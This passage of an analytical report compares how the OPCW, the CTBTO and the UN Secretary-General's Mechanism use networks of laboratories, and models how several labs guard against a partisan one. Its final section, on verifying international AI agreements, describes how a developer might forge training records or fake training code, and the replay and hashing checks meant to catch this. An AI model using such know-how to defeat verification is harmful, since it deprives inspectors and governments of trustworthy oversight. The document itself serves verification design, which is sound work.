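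For the official tests, the OPCW provides some of that reassurance by using laboratories from countries that do not trust each other much. According to the OPCW (2025), Porton Down was due to help prepare the eleventh biomedical test, in 2026, and a Chinese military medical laboratory was due to help evaluate it. A Norwegian laboratory was to prepare the 60th environmental test that autumn, and an American one was to evaluate it. A government that complained of biased marking one year might have its own chemists marking a test the next year.

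### Where the laboratories are

The network has grown from 21 laboratories in 17 countries in 2014 to 29 laboratories on the March 2026 list, but only about one in eight of the OPCW's 193 member states has one. Fourteen are in Europe, including Russia's two, and ten are in Asia from Iran eastwards. The United States has two, and Türkiye, Australia and Brazil have one each. No African or Arab country has one, although investigators have collected much of their evidence in Syria.

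Money and practice explain much of this. Few countries have a reason to keep chemists who specialise in nerve agents, and those that do usually employ them in the armed forces. At least 19 of the 29 laboratories have names that refer to defence or the military. Dstl calls its designated laboratory a "critical UK sovereign capability", meaning one Britain wants under its own control.

The gap may be closing slowly. Six laboratories from five African countries took part in the 58th test. The laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa each reported all seven chemicals and lost one mark for insufficient data. The Tanzanian laboratory, which took the test on a trial basis, reported six but documented none of them well enough. These chemists can evidently find the substances, and teaching them to document their findings should be easier than building a laboratory from nothing.

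The OPCW helps laboratories work toward designation. A new laboratory usually starts with a simpler exam, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test. The OPCW also pairs less experienced laboratories with established ones and arranges staff exchanges between them. Its notices from early 2026 include one for a two-week course for African chemists at the South African laboratory. Designation is still slow, because a laboratory needs three successful proficiency tests in a row, which takes at least a year and a half even if it enters every one.

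For now, an African government that asks the OPCW to investigate an attack has to rely on chemists who work for governments on other continents. Their proficiency-test grades are good evidence that they can do the job, but not that they would report honestly if their own government disliked the answer.

### What an A cannot show

Laboratories know when they are taking a proficiency test. The OPCW announces the date months ahead and names the laboratory that will send the samples. Participants can clear their schedules, service their instruments and assign their best staff, so the grades measure what a laboratory can do at its best, and its routine work may be worse.

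The larger problem is that a test gives people little reason to lie. Governments want their laboratories to get A's because designation brings prestige and a role in investigations, so a chemist who reports the truth also does what the government wants.

In the 2025 biomedical test, two Russian laboratories, one of them military, correctly identified A-230 and A-232, close relatives of the agent used in Salisbury. Porton Down, three American laboratories and an Iranian one got the same answers. In the 58th environmental test, Britain, China, Iran, Russia and the United States all had laboratories that earned an A. These governments have accused one another of using chemical weapons, hiding them or inventing evidence about them, yet their chemists agree almost perfectly on test samples, when no accusation is at stake.

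That agreement is still useful in a dispute. If a laboratory that had repeatedly earned A's reported nothing in a sample where others had found a Novichok at an easily detectable level, its government could hardly blame a lack of skill, as it could if the laboratory were untested. The remaining explanations would be that the portions differed, someone had made a rare mistake, or someone was lying.

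In principle, the OPCW could test honesty too. It could prepare a sample, present it as evidence from a real attack, let a laboratory believe that its own government was the suspect, and see what the laboratory reported. But the OPCW would be deceiving one of its own members, and if the exercise leaked, it would look like the fabrication of evidence that accused states already allege. Russia caused a diplomatic incident over a single control sample in 2018, and an invented attack would be far harder to explain.

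## Treaty bodies that have no laboratory of their own

The IAEA and the OPCW each have a laboratory that handles samples even when outside chemists analyse them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which monitors for nuclear explosions, has no laboratory of its own and relies on national laboratories to check a few hundred air filters a year. The UN Secretary-General also has none, but can investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks using laboratories that governments have volunteered. No Secretary-General has yet investigated an alleged biological attack.

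### Air filters and the test ban

The test-ban treaty is not yet in force, but the CTBTO already runs most of its monitoring network. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada raises the bar*. Some stations detect shock waves, while others draw air through a filter and measure the gamma rays from any radioactive dust it catches. These measurements go to a data centre in Vienna, where software analyses them and staff correct the results. The centre then sorts the filter samples into five levels, as the CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* describes. Level 5, the highest, is for samples with at least two radioactive substances that could have come from a nuclear explosion.

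The CTBTO therefore has its own measurement before any laboratory receives the filter. The laboratories confirm that measurement, make more precise ones, resolve doubts about suspicious substances, and measure samples for stations whose detectors have failed. *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network*, by Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues, reports that the laboratories analysed 4,587 particulate samples (dust filters, not gas samples) between January 2006 and July 2025. Of these, 3,700 were routine quality checks and only 176 were high-priority samples, including some ordinary filters that stations treated as urgent for practice.

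This makes it harder for a laboratory to cheat. To hide radioactive barium, it would have to contradict a measurement that Vienna already has. It would have more freedom to misreport traces too faint for the station to detect. The laboratories are also a check on the stations, which are often run by agencies of the host country, such as Health Canada.

For the routine checks, the CTBTO picks one recent filter from each of its 73 certified stations every three months. The station sends it to one laboratory, normally chosen at random. The host country may exclude up to a quarter of the certified laboratories, according to Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues in *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme*. There are 14, so it can exclude three. A government can use this rule to keep its filters away from a rival, but not to steer them reliably to a particular friendly laboratory, because excluding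 three others raises that laboratory's chance of selection only from 7% to 9%.

The station cuts a Level 5 filter in half and sends one half to the nearest laboratory and the other to a randomly chosen one. Anyone can predict the nearest laboratory, and it may belong to the host country, so the random choice provides most of the protection. The filters go straight from the station to the laboratories, so no central laboratory can relabel them or add a control sample on the way.

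To compare a station with a laboratory, the CTBTO uses beryllium-7, a natural radioactive substance that is present in nearly every filter. One of its two measures divides the difference between the results by their combined uncertainty:

ζ = (station's result − laboratory's result) / √(u²station + u²laboratory)

Here u is the uncertainty that each side states. In November 2023 one station's result was 17.5% below the laboratory's, a gap four times the combined uncertainty. The overall results were:

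| Filters | Period | Agree | Questionable | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2006 to July 2025 | 72.8% | 11.2% | 16.0% |
| Routine | 2023–2024 | 86.6% | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| High-priority | 2006 to July 2025 | 56.3% | 34.1% | 9.7% |
| High-priority | 2023–2024 | 53.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |

Nizamska and colleagues describe the recent results as in good agreement. That is fair for the routine filters but generous for the high-priority ones. However, there were only 15 high-priority filters in 2023 and 2024, and five disagreements are too few to show a trend. The likely cause is the cutting, because dust may lie unevenly on a filter and each laboratory gets only half of it. If the two laboratories disagreed about a real explosion, each could blame the cutting for the difference.

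The routine checks find faults. At one station, recalibrating the detector brought its results back into line with the laboratory's. The checks also give everyone practice at shipping, which often goes wrong. In 2023 and 2024 the CTBTO had to cancel 46 analyses, about 8% of the number its schedule implies, mostly because parcels got lost, stuck or sent back by customs.

### How the CTBTO tests its laboratories

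The treaty names the 16 laboratories, each in a different country, so the CTBTO cannot recruit new ones as the IAEA does for its own network. Russia's laboratory belongs to the defence ministry, and Britain's is the Atomic Weapons Establishment. Two of the 16 are still uncertified, and only five are certified to analyse noble gases such as xenon, which can seep out of an underground test even when all the radioactive dust stays trapped underground.

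Certified laboratories take a proficiency test every year, in which they identify the radioactive substances in a sample and measure the amount of each. Over the past decade, 95% of the reported results have been passes, according to Rozmaric and colleagues. CTBTO staff also visit each laboratory about every three years and usually find 10 to 20 things to correct, which typically takes the laboratory two to six months. Because the laboratories nearly always pass the tests, these findings suggest that the visits reveal problems the tests miss.

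The CTBTO has no laboratory, so it relies on outside suppliers for its test materials. Its *Request for Proposal* (2022) invited bids to prepare them. Paying a supplier avoids the OPCW's problem of giving laboratories an A grade for preparing samples, as long as the supplier is not also being tested.

### A list of volunteers for biological attacks

The UN General Assembly set up the Secretary-General's Mechanism in 1987. Any UN member can ask for an investigation of an alleged chemical or biological attack, and the Security Council cannot veto it. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) lists six investigations, including three that began before 1987. All six concerned chemical weapons or toxins. Investigators confirmed an attack in two, found no evidence in one and reached no firm conclusion in the other three.

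The OPCW would now deal with most chemical cases, so governments have concentrated on preparing the Mechanism for biological ones. The Mechanism has no permanent investigators. Governments nominate laboratories to a roster, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps confidential. The nomination form in UNODA's *Updated Appendices to the UNSGM Guidelines & Procedures* includes questions about accreditation and proficiency tests but sets no minimum grade. Unlike OPCW designation, a place on the roster requires only a government's nomination. The laboratories for an investigation are chosen after an allegation, as they were for the Iraqi warheads. The head of the mission chooses them from the roster.

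Biology has no equivalent of OPCW designation, partly for political reasons. The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 members but no inspectorate, so nobody has the authority to make laboratories take tests or to remove those that fail. Governments began negotiating a verification system in 1994, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group has resumed the subject, but its August 2026 session produced only a short procedural report and another revision of a draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

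The other reason is scientific. Sarin does not occur in nature, so if two laboratories find it in a crater, that is strong evidence of a chemical attack. Finding plague bacteria in a sick person is weaker evidence of an attack, because people also catch plague naturally. To tell an attack from a natural outbreak, investigators need to know which strain it is, whether anyone has altered it and whether the pattern of cases is unusual. The outbreak may also have begun weeks before anyone asked for an investigation, so investigators may have to rely on samples that local doctors took earlier.

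### What the Spiez workshops have achieved

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that Lavrov named during the Salisbury dispute, held ten workshops between 2015 and 2025 to turn the laboratories on the roster into a working network. Spiez Laboratory's *Support for the UNSGM* (2026) explains that the workshops were needed because biological laboratories lack quality controls comparable to those for chemical weapons analysis, so governments could more easily question or reject their results.

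Some of the work is administrative. In a past mission, samples reached a laboratory only two days after the formal request, according to Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2024). In that time a laboratory may need permission from its government, customs clearance and a contract with the UN. Swiss and American experts have drafted a model contract so that laboratories can settle most of this in advance. Another group has written a standard form for results, with a detachable first part that identifies the laboratory.

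The workshops also helped to start a series of comparison exercises. The largest programme is RefBio, funded by Germany and run since 2017 by its public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute. China, Denmark and Sweden have organised others. This variety is useful because opponents of Western governments could more easily dismiss a network that only those governments had tested.

Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025) gives recent RefBio results. Thirty laboratories from 19 countries took part in an exercise on plague bacteria, and most identified the species. Naming the strain was harder. Five of the 19 laboratories that completed this task with live samples got it wrong, and with killed bacteria the success rate was 53% to 60%. Laboratories did better with the family of viruses that includes Ebola, naming the species correctly in 97.3% of cases and,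 among those that tried, the strain in 93.4%. When laboratories had to describe signs of engineering from genetic data, the success rate fell to 57% for one set of data.

The laboratories are therefore good at the easier task of identifying which organism is present, but less reliable on the details that would help to show whether someone released it. Some laboratories reconstructed an organism's genome perfectly but missed what was important in it. The 2024 workshop report called performance at strain level very good, but the 2025 report, which covers all the RefBio exercises on bacteria, calls it low. The later judgement fits the published figures for bacteria better.

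These exercises were also easier than a real case, because until 2025 the participants knew which organism to look for. RefBio planned to stop telling them in 2026. Participation is voluntary, and only 35 laboratories have taken part in RefBio's virus exercises since 2018. Some of those may not be on the roster. Even allowing for laboratories that specialise in bacteria, toxins or chemicals, many laboratories on the roster probably have little or no test record.

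### The roster and its funding in 2026

The roster grew from 92 laboratories in November 2024 to 97 in December 2025 and 102 by July 2026. The last two figures come from the January and July 2026 issues of UNODA's newsletter, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism*. The total is a poor measure of readiness, because a government can add a laboratory simply by nominating it. Africa and Latin America remain underrepresented, and few of the laboratories work on diseases that affect only animals or plants. In April 2026 UNODA asked everyone on the roster to update their details so that it could look for gaps in expertise.

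Donors pay for these preparations. In January, UNODA warned that funding for 2026 was "less predictable" and that it might have to cut activities. It seems to have avoided major cuts so far. Britain gave another $847,500 in March, and by July UNODA had run three training courses. Germany funds RefBio separately, and its current phase of funding ends in 2027. If Germany did not renew it, the Mechanism would lose its main source of regular laboratory tests, and the UN has no laboratory that could take over.

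### Does routine work explain the difference?

Comparing the two bodies suggests that a network can do without a central laboratory when the work is routine and the methods are settled, but that this is harder when cases are rare and contested and the methods are unsettled. The CTBTO's laboratories repeatedly measure the same kinds of radioactive substances, and a mistake on an ordinary filter does little harm. The Mechanism's laboratories have never analysed a sample from an alleged biological attack for the UN, and their first case could be one that governments already dispute.

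But the CTBTO also has advantages besides routine work. It has its own monitoring network and data centre, a treaty that names its laboratories, and the authority to test them. A body with only the laboratories would be in a weaker position, however routine its work was.

Routine work also does not settle the hard cases. In May 2010 the CTBTO's station on Okinawa detected radioactive barium and lanthanum, which nuclear fission produces. Two laboratories then analysed the strongest sample and found caesium-137 at a level too faint for the station to detect. They reported 0.45 and 0.44 microbecquerels per cubic metre of air, although the second figure was much less precise. Some scientists concluded that North Korea had secretly tested a small bomb. Others were unconvinced, partly because nobody had found a matching seismic signal. When researchers reported one in 2015, another group argued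 that it looked like an earthquake. The laboratories' agreement could not establish what had caused the radioactivity. CTBTO (2013) linked xenon over Japan to a North Korean test more easily, because North Korea had announced that test.

The Mechanism achieved its best result in the 2013 sarin case in Syria, even though such cases are rare and this one was fiercely contested. The UN could use the OPCW's central laboratory and its network, where chemists had practised on test samples for years, so the rarity of real attacks mattered less. Some participants at the 2025 Spiez workshop suggested a "hub laboratory" to process and split samples for future missions, apparently because biology lacks such support.

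Toxins offer a better test of whether rarity is the main obstacle, because both the OPCW and the Mechanism may investigate them. Toxin attacks are also rare, but toxins are chemicals, so the OPCW can test laboratories on them. In its first trial test, on the shellfish poison saxitoxin, 22 of 27 laboratories got an A and four reported something that was not there. No laboratory made that error in the next trial, on ricin, though ricin may have been easier and there have been only two trials. Still, the OPCW is moving towards designating laboratories for toxins without waiting for experience from more attacks, which suggests that rare cases are manageable if laboratories have agreed methods and a body with the authority to test them.

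## How much protection several laboratories give against a partisan one

Treaty bodies use several laboratories partly so that one dishonest laboratory cannot decide a case. A simple model gives only a rough illustration of how well this works, because nobody knows how many laboratories would lie for their governments, and officials do not choose laboratories by lot.

### Two laboratories or three

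Suppose a treaty body can choose from 25 laboratories, the number of OPCW-designated laboratories that were not under suspension in March 2026. Twenty of them report what they find. The other five are partisan, meaning that they report what their governments want, and all five governments want the same wrong answer. Every laboratory is competent and receives an identical portion of the sample. The body chooses laboratories at random.

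If it draws one laboratory, the chance of a wrong answer is 5 in 25, or 20%.

If the body draws two laboratories, there are 300 possible pairs, and both laboratories are partisan in 10 of them. A body that accuses a state only when both laboratories find a banned chemical would therefore accuse an innocent state at most 3.3% of the time. But a single partisan laboratory can block a true finding, and 110 of the 300 pairs (36.7%) include at least one. A guilty state favored by the partisan laboratories would therefore be more likely to escape accusation under this rule than if the body used only one laboratory.

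There are 2,300 ways to draw three laboratories. Two of the three are partisan in 200 of these draws and all three in another 10, so under a majority vote partisan laboratories decide the result in 210 draws, or 9.1%. They can then clear a guilty state or condemn an innocent one. The percentage is the same if the body starts with two laboratories and calls in a third only when they disagree. Adding a tie-breaker to two laboratories therefore makes a cover-up much harder but a false accusation easier.

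| Laboratories and rule | Innocent state accused | Guilty state not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two, both must find the chemical | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Three, all must find the chemical | 0.4% | 50.4% |
| Three, majority decides | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Five, majority decides | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Seven, majority decides | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Under majority voting, more laboratories clearly give better protection against a partisan one, but they need more sample material. Five laboratories would use all the portions that OPCW inspectors normally set aside for off-site analysis.

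The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because governments that would lie do not all want the same verdict. If the governments behind three of the five laboratories wanted an accusation and the other two wanted an acquittal, a majority of three would accuse an innocent state 2.9% of the time and clear a guilty one 1.0% of the time. This is a good reason to have laboratories in rival countries.

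In practice, experts also weigh evidence instead of counting votes. In the 1998 dispute over Iraq's warheads, Inter Press Service (1998) reported that only the American laboratory had found clear traces of VX, on 11 fragments, so a majority vote of the three laboratories might well have cleared Iraq. According to the United Nations letter, the French chemists told the expert panel that they could no longer confirm two results they had reported earlier. The panel still found against Iraq.

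### Replacing one of the three with an in-house laboratory

Suppose that one of the three laboratories belongs to the treaty body and always reports the truth. The majority is then wrong only if both national laboratories are partisan, so the risk falls from 9.1% to 3.3% in either direction. This is slightly lower than the risk with a majority of five national laboratories.

No laboratory is perfectly reliable, so let q be the probability that the in-house laboratory gives the wrong answer, whatever the other two do. If exactly one of the national laboratories is partisan, which happens in 100 of the 300 pairs, the in-house laboratory has the deciding vote. The risk is then:

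risk = 3.3% + 33.3% × q

This stays below 9.1% as long as q is less than about 17%, so an in-house laboratory that was wrong in one case out of six would still be slightly better than a third national laboratory.

### Keeping out the states in the dispute

A treaty body could exclude the laboratories of the accusing and accused states. China, Russia, South Korea and the United States each have two designated laboratories in good standing, so a dispute between two of these countries would remove four of the 25. The two governments presumably want opposite answers, so two of the four laboratories might be partisans for the wrong answer. Excluding all four would then leave three partisans among 21 laboratories. The risk would fall to 4.1% with three national laboratories, and to 1.4% with two national laboratories and a reliable in-house one.

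The remaining risk comes from laboratories in countries allied with the state that wants the wrong answer. Excluding those laboratories too would remove the risk, but governments would then argue about who counts as an ally. A simpler rule would be never to use two laboratories from the same country. A random draw would produce such a pair only four times in 300, but these pairs are the least likely to act independently.

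### Hiding which sample is real

Blind analysis also lowers the risk. A partisan analyst who must guess which vial holds the real sample may conceal the control chemical by mistake and correctly report the nerve agent. If each partisan laboratory guesses right half the time, independently of the others, the risk falls from 9.1% to 2.4% with three national laboratories, and from 3.3% to 0.8% with a reliable in-house laboratory.

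An analyst who wants to falsely report a nerve agent has a similar problem, because an innocent state's sample and the blank are both clean. News reports that name the suspected poison can help with a cover-up, but they do not help the analyst distinguish the real sample from the blank here. Blinding is therefore probably better at preventing false accusations than cover-ups.

### When honest laboratories make the same mistake

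The analysis so far has assumed that every honest laboratory is right. But if they all use the same flawed method, they may all make the same error.

Condorcet's jury theorem addresses this problem in voting. It holds that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out that the theorem fails without independence. For example, the majority of a thousand voters who all rely on the same piece of information is no more likely to be right than any one of them.

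Partial dependence is harder to deal with. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports Kaniovski's finding that two groups with the same correlation between each pair of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. A treaty body could likewise measure how often pairs of laboratories make the same mistake and still not know how far to trust three of them together. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows how to express the influence of an outside "opinion leader" on voters as a correlation. A powerful ally that pressed several governments at once would have much the same effect on their laboratories.

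Measurement specialists call an error "dark uncertainty" when it shows up only when someone compares independent results. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) examines 16 measurements of the strength of gravity. A standard test of whether they agreed within their stated uncertainties gave a score of 198, when about 15 would have been normal. These were careful experiments, and nobody had a political reason to distort them. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, adds that errors in the model behind a method stay hidden as long as everyone uses that method. Matching results from two different kinds of instrument may therefore be more reassuring than matching results from ten similar instruments.

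In the OPCW's 58th proficiency test, nine of the 25 regular participants failed on the same chemical, according to the OPCW results. The 25 lost 28 marks across seven chemicals, an average of four per chemical. If four laboratories had failed on each chemical, the chance that two laboratories picked at random had both failed on a given one would have been 2%. For the chemical that nine failed on, the chance was 12%.

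These were documentation failures, so they might not have misled anyone in a real case, and none of the nine was a designated laboratory in good standing. The OPCW's entry standard therefore seems to screen out much of this problem, but it cannot catch an error that the best laboratories share, especially if the examiners share it too.

If such an error affects 5% of cases, the risk rises to 13.7% with three national laboratories and to 8.2% with an in-house one. Adding laboratories that use the same method cannot bring the risk below 5%. An in-house laboratory using a different method could reveal the error, but a simple majority vote would then overrule the only laboratory that was right. A treaty body should therefore treat a disagreement between methods as a reason to investigate, even when the vote is two to one.

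### Pressure on the in-house laboratory

An in-house laboratory depends on several governments, although it belongs to no single one. The host country controls visas and licences for dangerous materials, and the largest funder can threaten to stop paying.

In 2021 the United States paid 25.3% of the IAEA's regular budget, more than twice China's 11.6%. Its regular and voluntary contributions together came to about $200 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (2021). Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed in Gevorgyan's *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026), said that member states fund the agency and instruct its head, while the secretariat must both be and appear impartial.

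The OPCW's experience in 2002 shows how far a large funder can go to remove an organisation's head. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids the organisation's staff to take instructions from any government. That March the United States, a major contributor, proposed a motion of no confidence in the Director-General, José Bustani, which failed in the Executive Council. The United States then obtained a special session of all the member states, which dismissed him in April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. These details are in *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes. The OPCW attributed the dismissal to a loss of confidence in Bustani, while he blamed political pressure.

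Although the dispute was not about a laboratory result, the Director-General chooses the laboratories for each case, and any successor would know that a major funder had helped to remove the previous one. Pressure on senior officials is also more dangerous than pressure on chemists, because the officials hold the key to the sample codes, while the chemists may not know which sample is which.

This pressure raises q in the model, but the average value of q could be misleading, because an in-house laboratory might be right about thousands of routine samples and still give way in the few cases its main funder cares about. If it gave way in half of those cases, the risk in them would be 20%, no better than with one national laboratory drawn at random. If it always gave way, the risk would be 36.7%.

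The in-house laboratory and a national one might also come under pressure at the same time. The Netherlands, for example, hosts the OPCW and, according to the OPCW list, has a designated laboratory of its own. In a dispute involving the Netherlands, leaving out the Dutch laboratory would be a sensible precaution.

| Change to the model | Risk with three national laboratories | Risk with two national and one in-house |
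|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Exclude the states in the dispute | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Partisans have to guess which vial is real | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Honest laboratories share an error in 5% of cases | 13.7% | 8.2% |
| In-house laboratory gives way in half of cases | 9.1% | 20% |

Pressure on the in-house laboratory has the largest effect on the result here, though this depends on the assumed rate of one half. But each extra percentage point of shared error adds almost a full point to the risk, while each extra point of q adds only a third of a point. Of the two precautions, blinding helps more, provided that the analysts cannot tell the vials apart.

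### Whether neutrality makes a finding more convincing

A correct finding still has to persuade other governments, and who announces it seems to matter. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey about alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Some read that the United States had made the accusation, others that the International Criminal Court had. The American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty. The court's accusation was more persuasive than the American one, but its overall effects were small and often statistically insignificant.

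Officials may think differently from the public. Liese, Herold and colleagues (2021), in *The heart of bureaucratic power*, asked ministry officials in 121 countries how far they relied on the expertise of nine international bodies. Officials who considered a body impartial were no more likely to defer to it. Their deference depended most on whether they thought the body dealt effectively with global problems. But the survey covered advice on agriculture and finance, and a ministry may take useful farming advice from a body whose accusations it would reject.

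People with firm opinions may not care where information comes from. In *Effect of international organizations' direct engagement with the public*, Kim, Woo and Yang (2026) found that Americans overall trusted COVID-19 information from the World Health Organization no more than information from their own health officials, although political independents did trust it more. If states behave similarly, a neutral laboratory is most useful for persuading undecided states.

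International ownership does not guarantee a reputation for neutrality either. TRT World Research Centre's *The Watchdog on a Leash*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, argues that the IAEA is seen as favouring states aligned with the West.

### The case for letting states' own laboratories take part

The opposing view is that a government will trust a result more if its own scientists helped to produce it, because they can tell ministers what they measured and the ministers don't have to take a foreigner's word for it. *Legitimacy Politics* (2023) provides some indirect support. In an experiment it reports from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, statements by member governments and campaign groups changed citizens' views of international organisations more than statements by the organisations themselves.

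The IAEA has tried this approach at Fukushima. In August 2023 Japan began releasing treated water from the wrecked nuclear plant into the sea, and China banned Japanese seafood. The IAEA later let other countries' experts collect samples to check the water independently (IAEA 2025). Laboratories from China, Russia, South Korea and Switzerland, along with the IAEA and the plant's operator, analysed water collected in April 2025, according to Japan's economy ministry, METI.

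In June 2025 China lifted part of the ban. Its customs department cited the international monitoring and China's own sampling, neither of which had found anything abnormal, according to RTHK's *China partially resumes Japanese seafood imports* (2025). China's participation seemed to have worked, although its foreign ministry said that China still opposed the discharge, according to China Daily. Lowy Institute's *Yesterday's stick, today's carrot* suggests that Beijing may have wanted to repair relations with Japan anyway.

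China suspended the imports again that November. Its foreign ministry said Japan had not supplied promised technical documents, and also complained about the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan, according to Asia News Network's *China halts imports of Japanese aquatic products, citing safety concerns* (2025). The Independent cited a report that China had told Japan the water needed further monitoring. Most likely, participation gave China a respectable reason to relax the ban when it wanted to, but did not stop it from reimposing it.

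A treaty body could get much of this benefit without giving the accused state a vote. If that state owns one of the five partisan laboratories, and its laboratory always fills one of the three voting places, the risk of a wrong majority rises from 9.1% to 31.2%. If its laboratory analyses a portion but three others decide, the risk is 6.1%. Its scientists could still publish their measurements and challenge everyone else's. If they confirmed a finding against their own government, that would be more persuasive than another confirmation from a rival.

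## What an AI verification body would have to analyse

Chemists at the OPCW and the IAEA analyse soil, blood, metal and dust, but most of the evidence under an AI agreement would be computer files. A model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it responds to text. During training, chips run batches of text through the model, calculate how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions, and adjust the weights slightly. Developers regularly save snapshots of the weights so that they can resume training after a crash. These snapshots, along with the training code and data, are the closest thing to a physical sample that shows how a developer made a model.

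In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) ask whether a developer made and used its model as declared, whether the model has the properties the agreement requires, and whether anyone is doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. No single piece of evidence can answer all three questions.

| Evidence | Analysis | Compute needed | Could a second laboratory repeat it? |
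|---|---|---|---|
| Training records and snapshots | Re-run random pieces of the training and compare the results | Very large | Yes, on matching hardware, for the same cost again |
| Data-centre traffic | Check that stored data are genuine and re-run some of the model's answers | Small | Yes, if the developer has kept the data |
| Chips | Count and locate them, then take a few apart and scan them | Almost no AI compute, but expensive microscopes | Only on a different chip |
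| The model | Test what it can do and how it behaves | Usually far less than training | Yes, if it has access to the same model |

### Chips and data-centre traffic

Chips are the most like an ordinary sample. Inspectors could count them and install cameras to check that none leave the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could start immediately if states let inspectors in. Inspectors would also need to know that the chips are no faster than their maker says and have no hidden functions. Baker and colleagues suggest picking a few chips at random, stripping off their layers (a modern chip can have up to 100) and scanning them. This destroys the chip, so a second laboratory would have to examine a different one. If the laboratories disagreed, it might be because the chips themselves differed, as the fragments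 of the Iraqi warheads might have.

Traffic is harder to collect because there is so much of it. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap on a link that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes that inspectors keep only a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data even slightly gives a completely different code. A device on the cables between the data centre and the outside world would send the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer stored the traffic itself.

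Inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to provide the matching data. A secure facility would then run the model on the recorded requests to check whether it gave the recorded answers. The hash works like a seal on a sample container, except that anyone with the data can check it.

If a share p of the records is false, k random checks will catch at least one with a probability of:

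1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96% chance of catching a developer who falsified one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. The checks also take little computing power. Suppose the model uses a trillion weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and each answer is 8,000 tokens long. Re-running 3,200 answers would take about 5×10¹⁹ operations. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so it would finish in roughly a day and a half.

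Nobody has yet tested the device in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Training replay, step by step

Training replay means re-running recorded pieces of a training run to check that the developer's record of it is true. It builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using replay to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would securely log values during training, and inspectors would later check that the declared run reproduced them. Choi and colleagues studied how a developer might forge the record, also in 2023. Baker and colleagues bring these ideas together, and a treaty body could apply them roughly as follows:

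1. Before training starts, the developer and the secretariat generate random numbers together. These determine the model's starting weights and the order of the training data.
2. During the run, the developer saves snapshots and gives the secretariat a hash of each one, along with hashes of the code and data.
3. The secretariat picks pairs of consecutive snapshots at random.
4. For each pair, the developer loads the earlier snapshot onto a secure cluster that both sides trust, with the code and data for that segment of the run.
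5. The laboratory trains the model from the earlier snapshot and compares the result with the later one.

A match shows that the recorded code and data lead from one snapshot to the next, but it does not prove that the developer trained the model that way. Someone could train a forbidden model and then construct a false record that ends with the same weights. The random numbers make this much harder, since many forgeries depend on carefully chosen starting weights or data order.

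A developer could also join the records of two runs. Random checks would probably miss the single segment containing the join, so inspectors would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. They could look for sudden jumps in the weights, or check that each snapshot has partly memorised the text the model was trained on most recently.

Another trick is to write "training" code that simply copies finished weights out of the data file. Baker and colleagues suggest preventing this by requiring every update to have the form:

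new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. The rule u has to be simple, for example under 10,000 characters of code.

Researchers have tested only some of these defences, and only in limited experiments, so a clever developer might find a way past all of them. The defences also suit pretraining better than reinforcement learning, which usually comes later. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a fixed collection of text, which the developer can shuffle in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Much of the training data does not exist until the model produces it, so the developer cannot shuffle it in advance. Inspectors would have to check how the developer generated the data instead, which is probably a weaker safeguard.

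### When honest results don't match

An honest replay may give slightly different weights, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time.

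A developer can prevent this by fixing the order of the calculations and recording every random choice. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind used fully deterministic computers to train its first Gemini model. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a leading model's results exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

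Repeating a computation exactly also requires the same type of chip, or software that imitates it perfectly. A laboratory with 1,000 chips would have to reproduce how a much larger cluster divided up its sums. This makes a second opinion harder to get than in chemistry, where laboratories can use different instruments.

Alternatively, specialists could agree in advance how far two honest replays may differ, as they do with the IAEA's target values. Baker and colleagues note that in some of Choi's experiments, random differences between runs on the same type of hardware were small compared with the signs of cheating.

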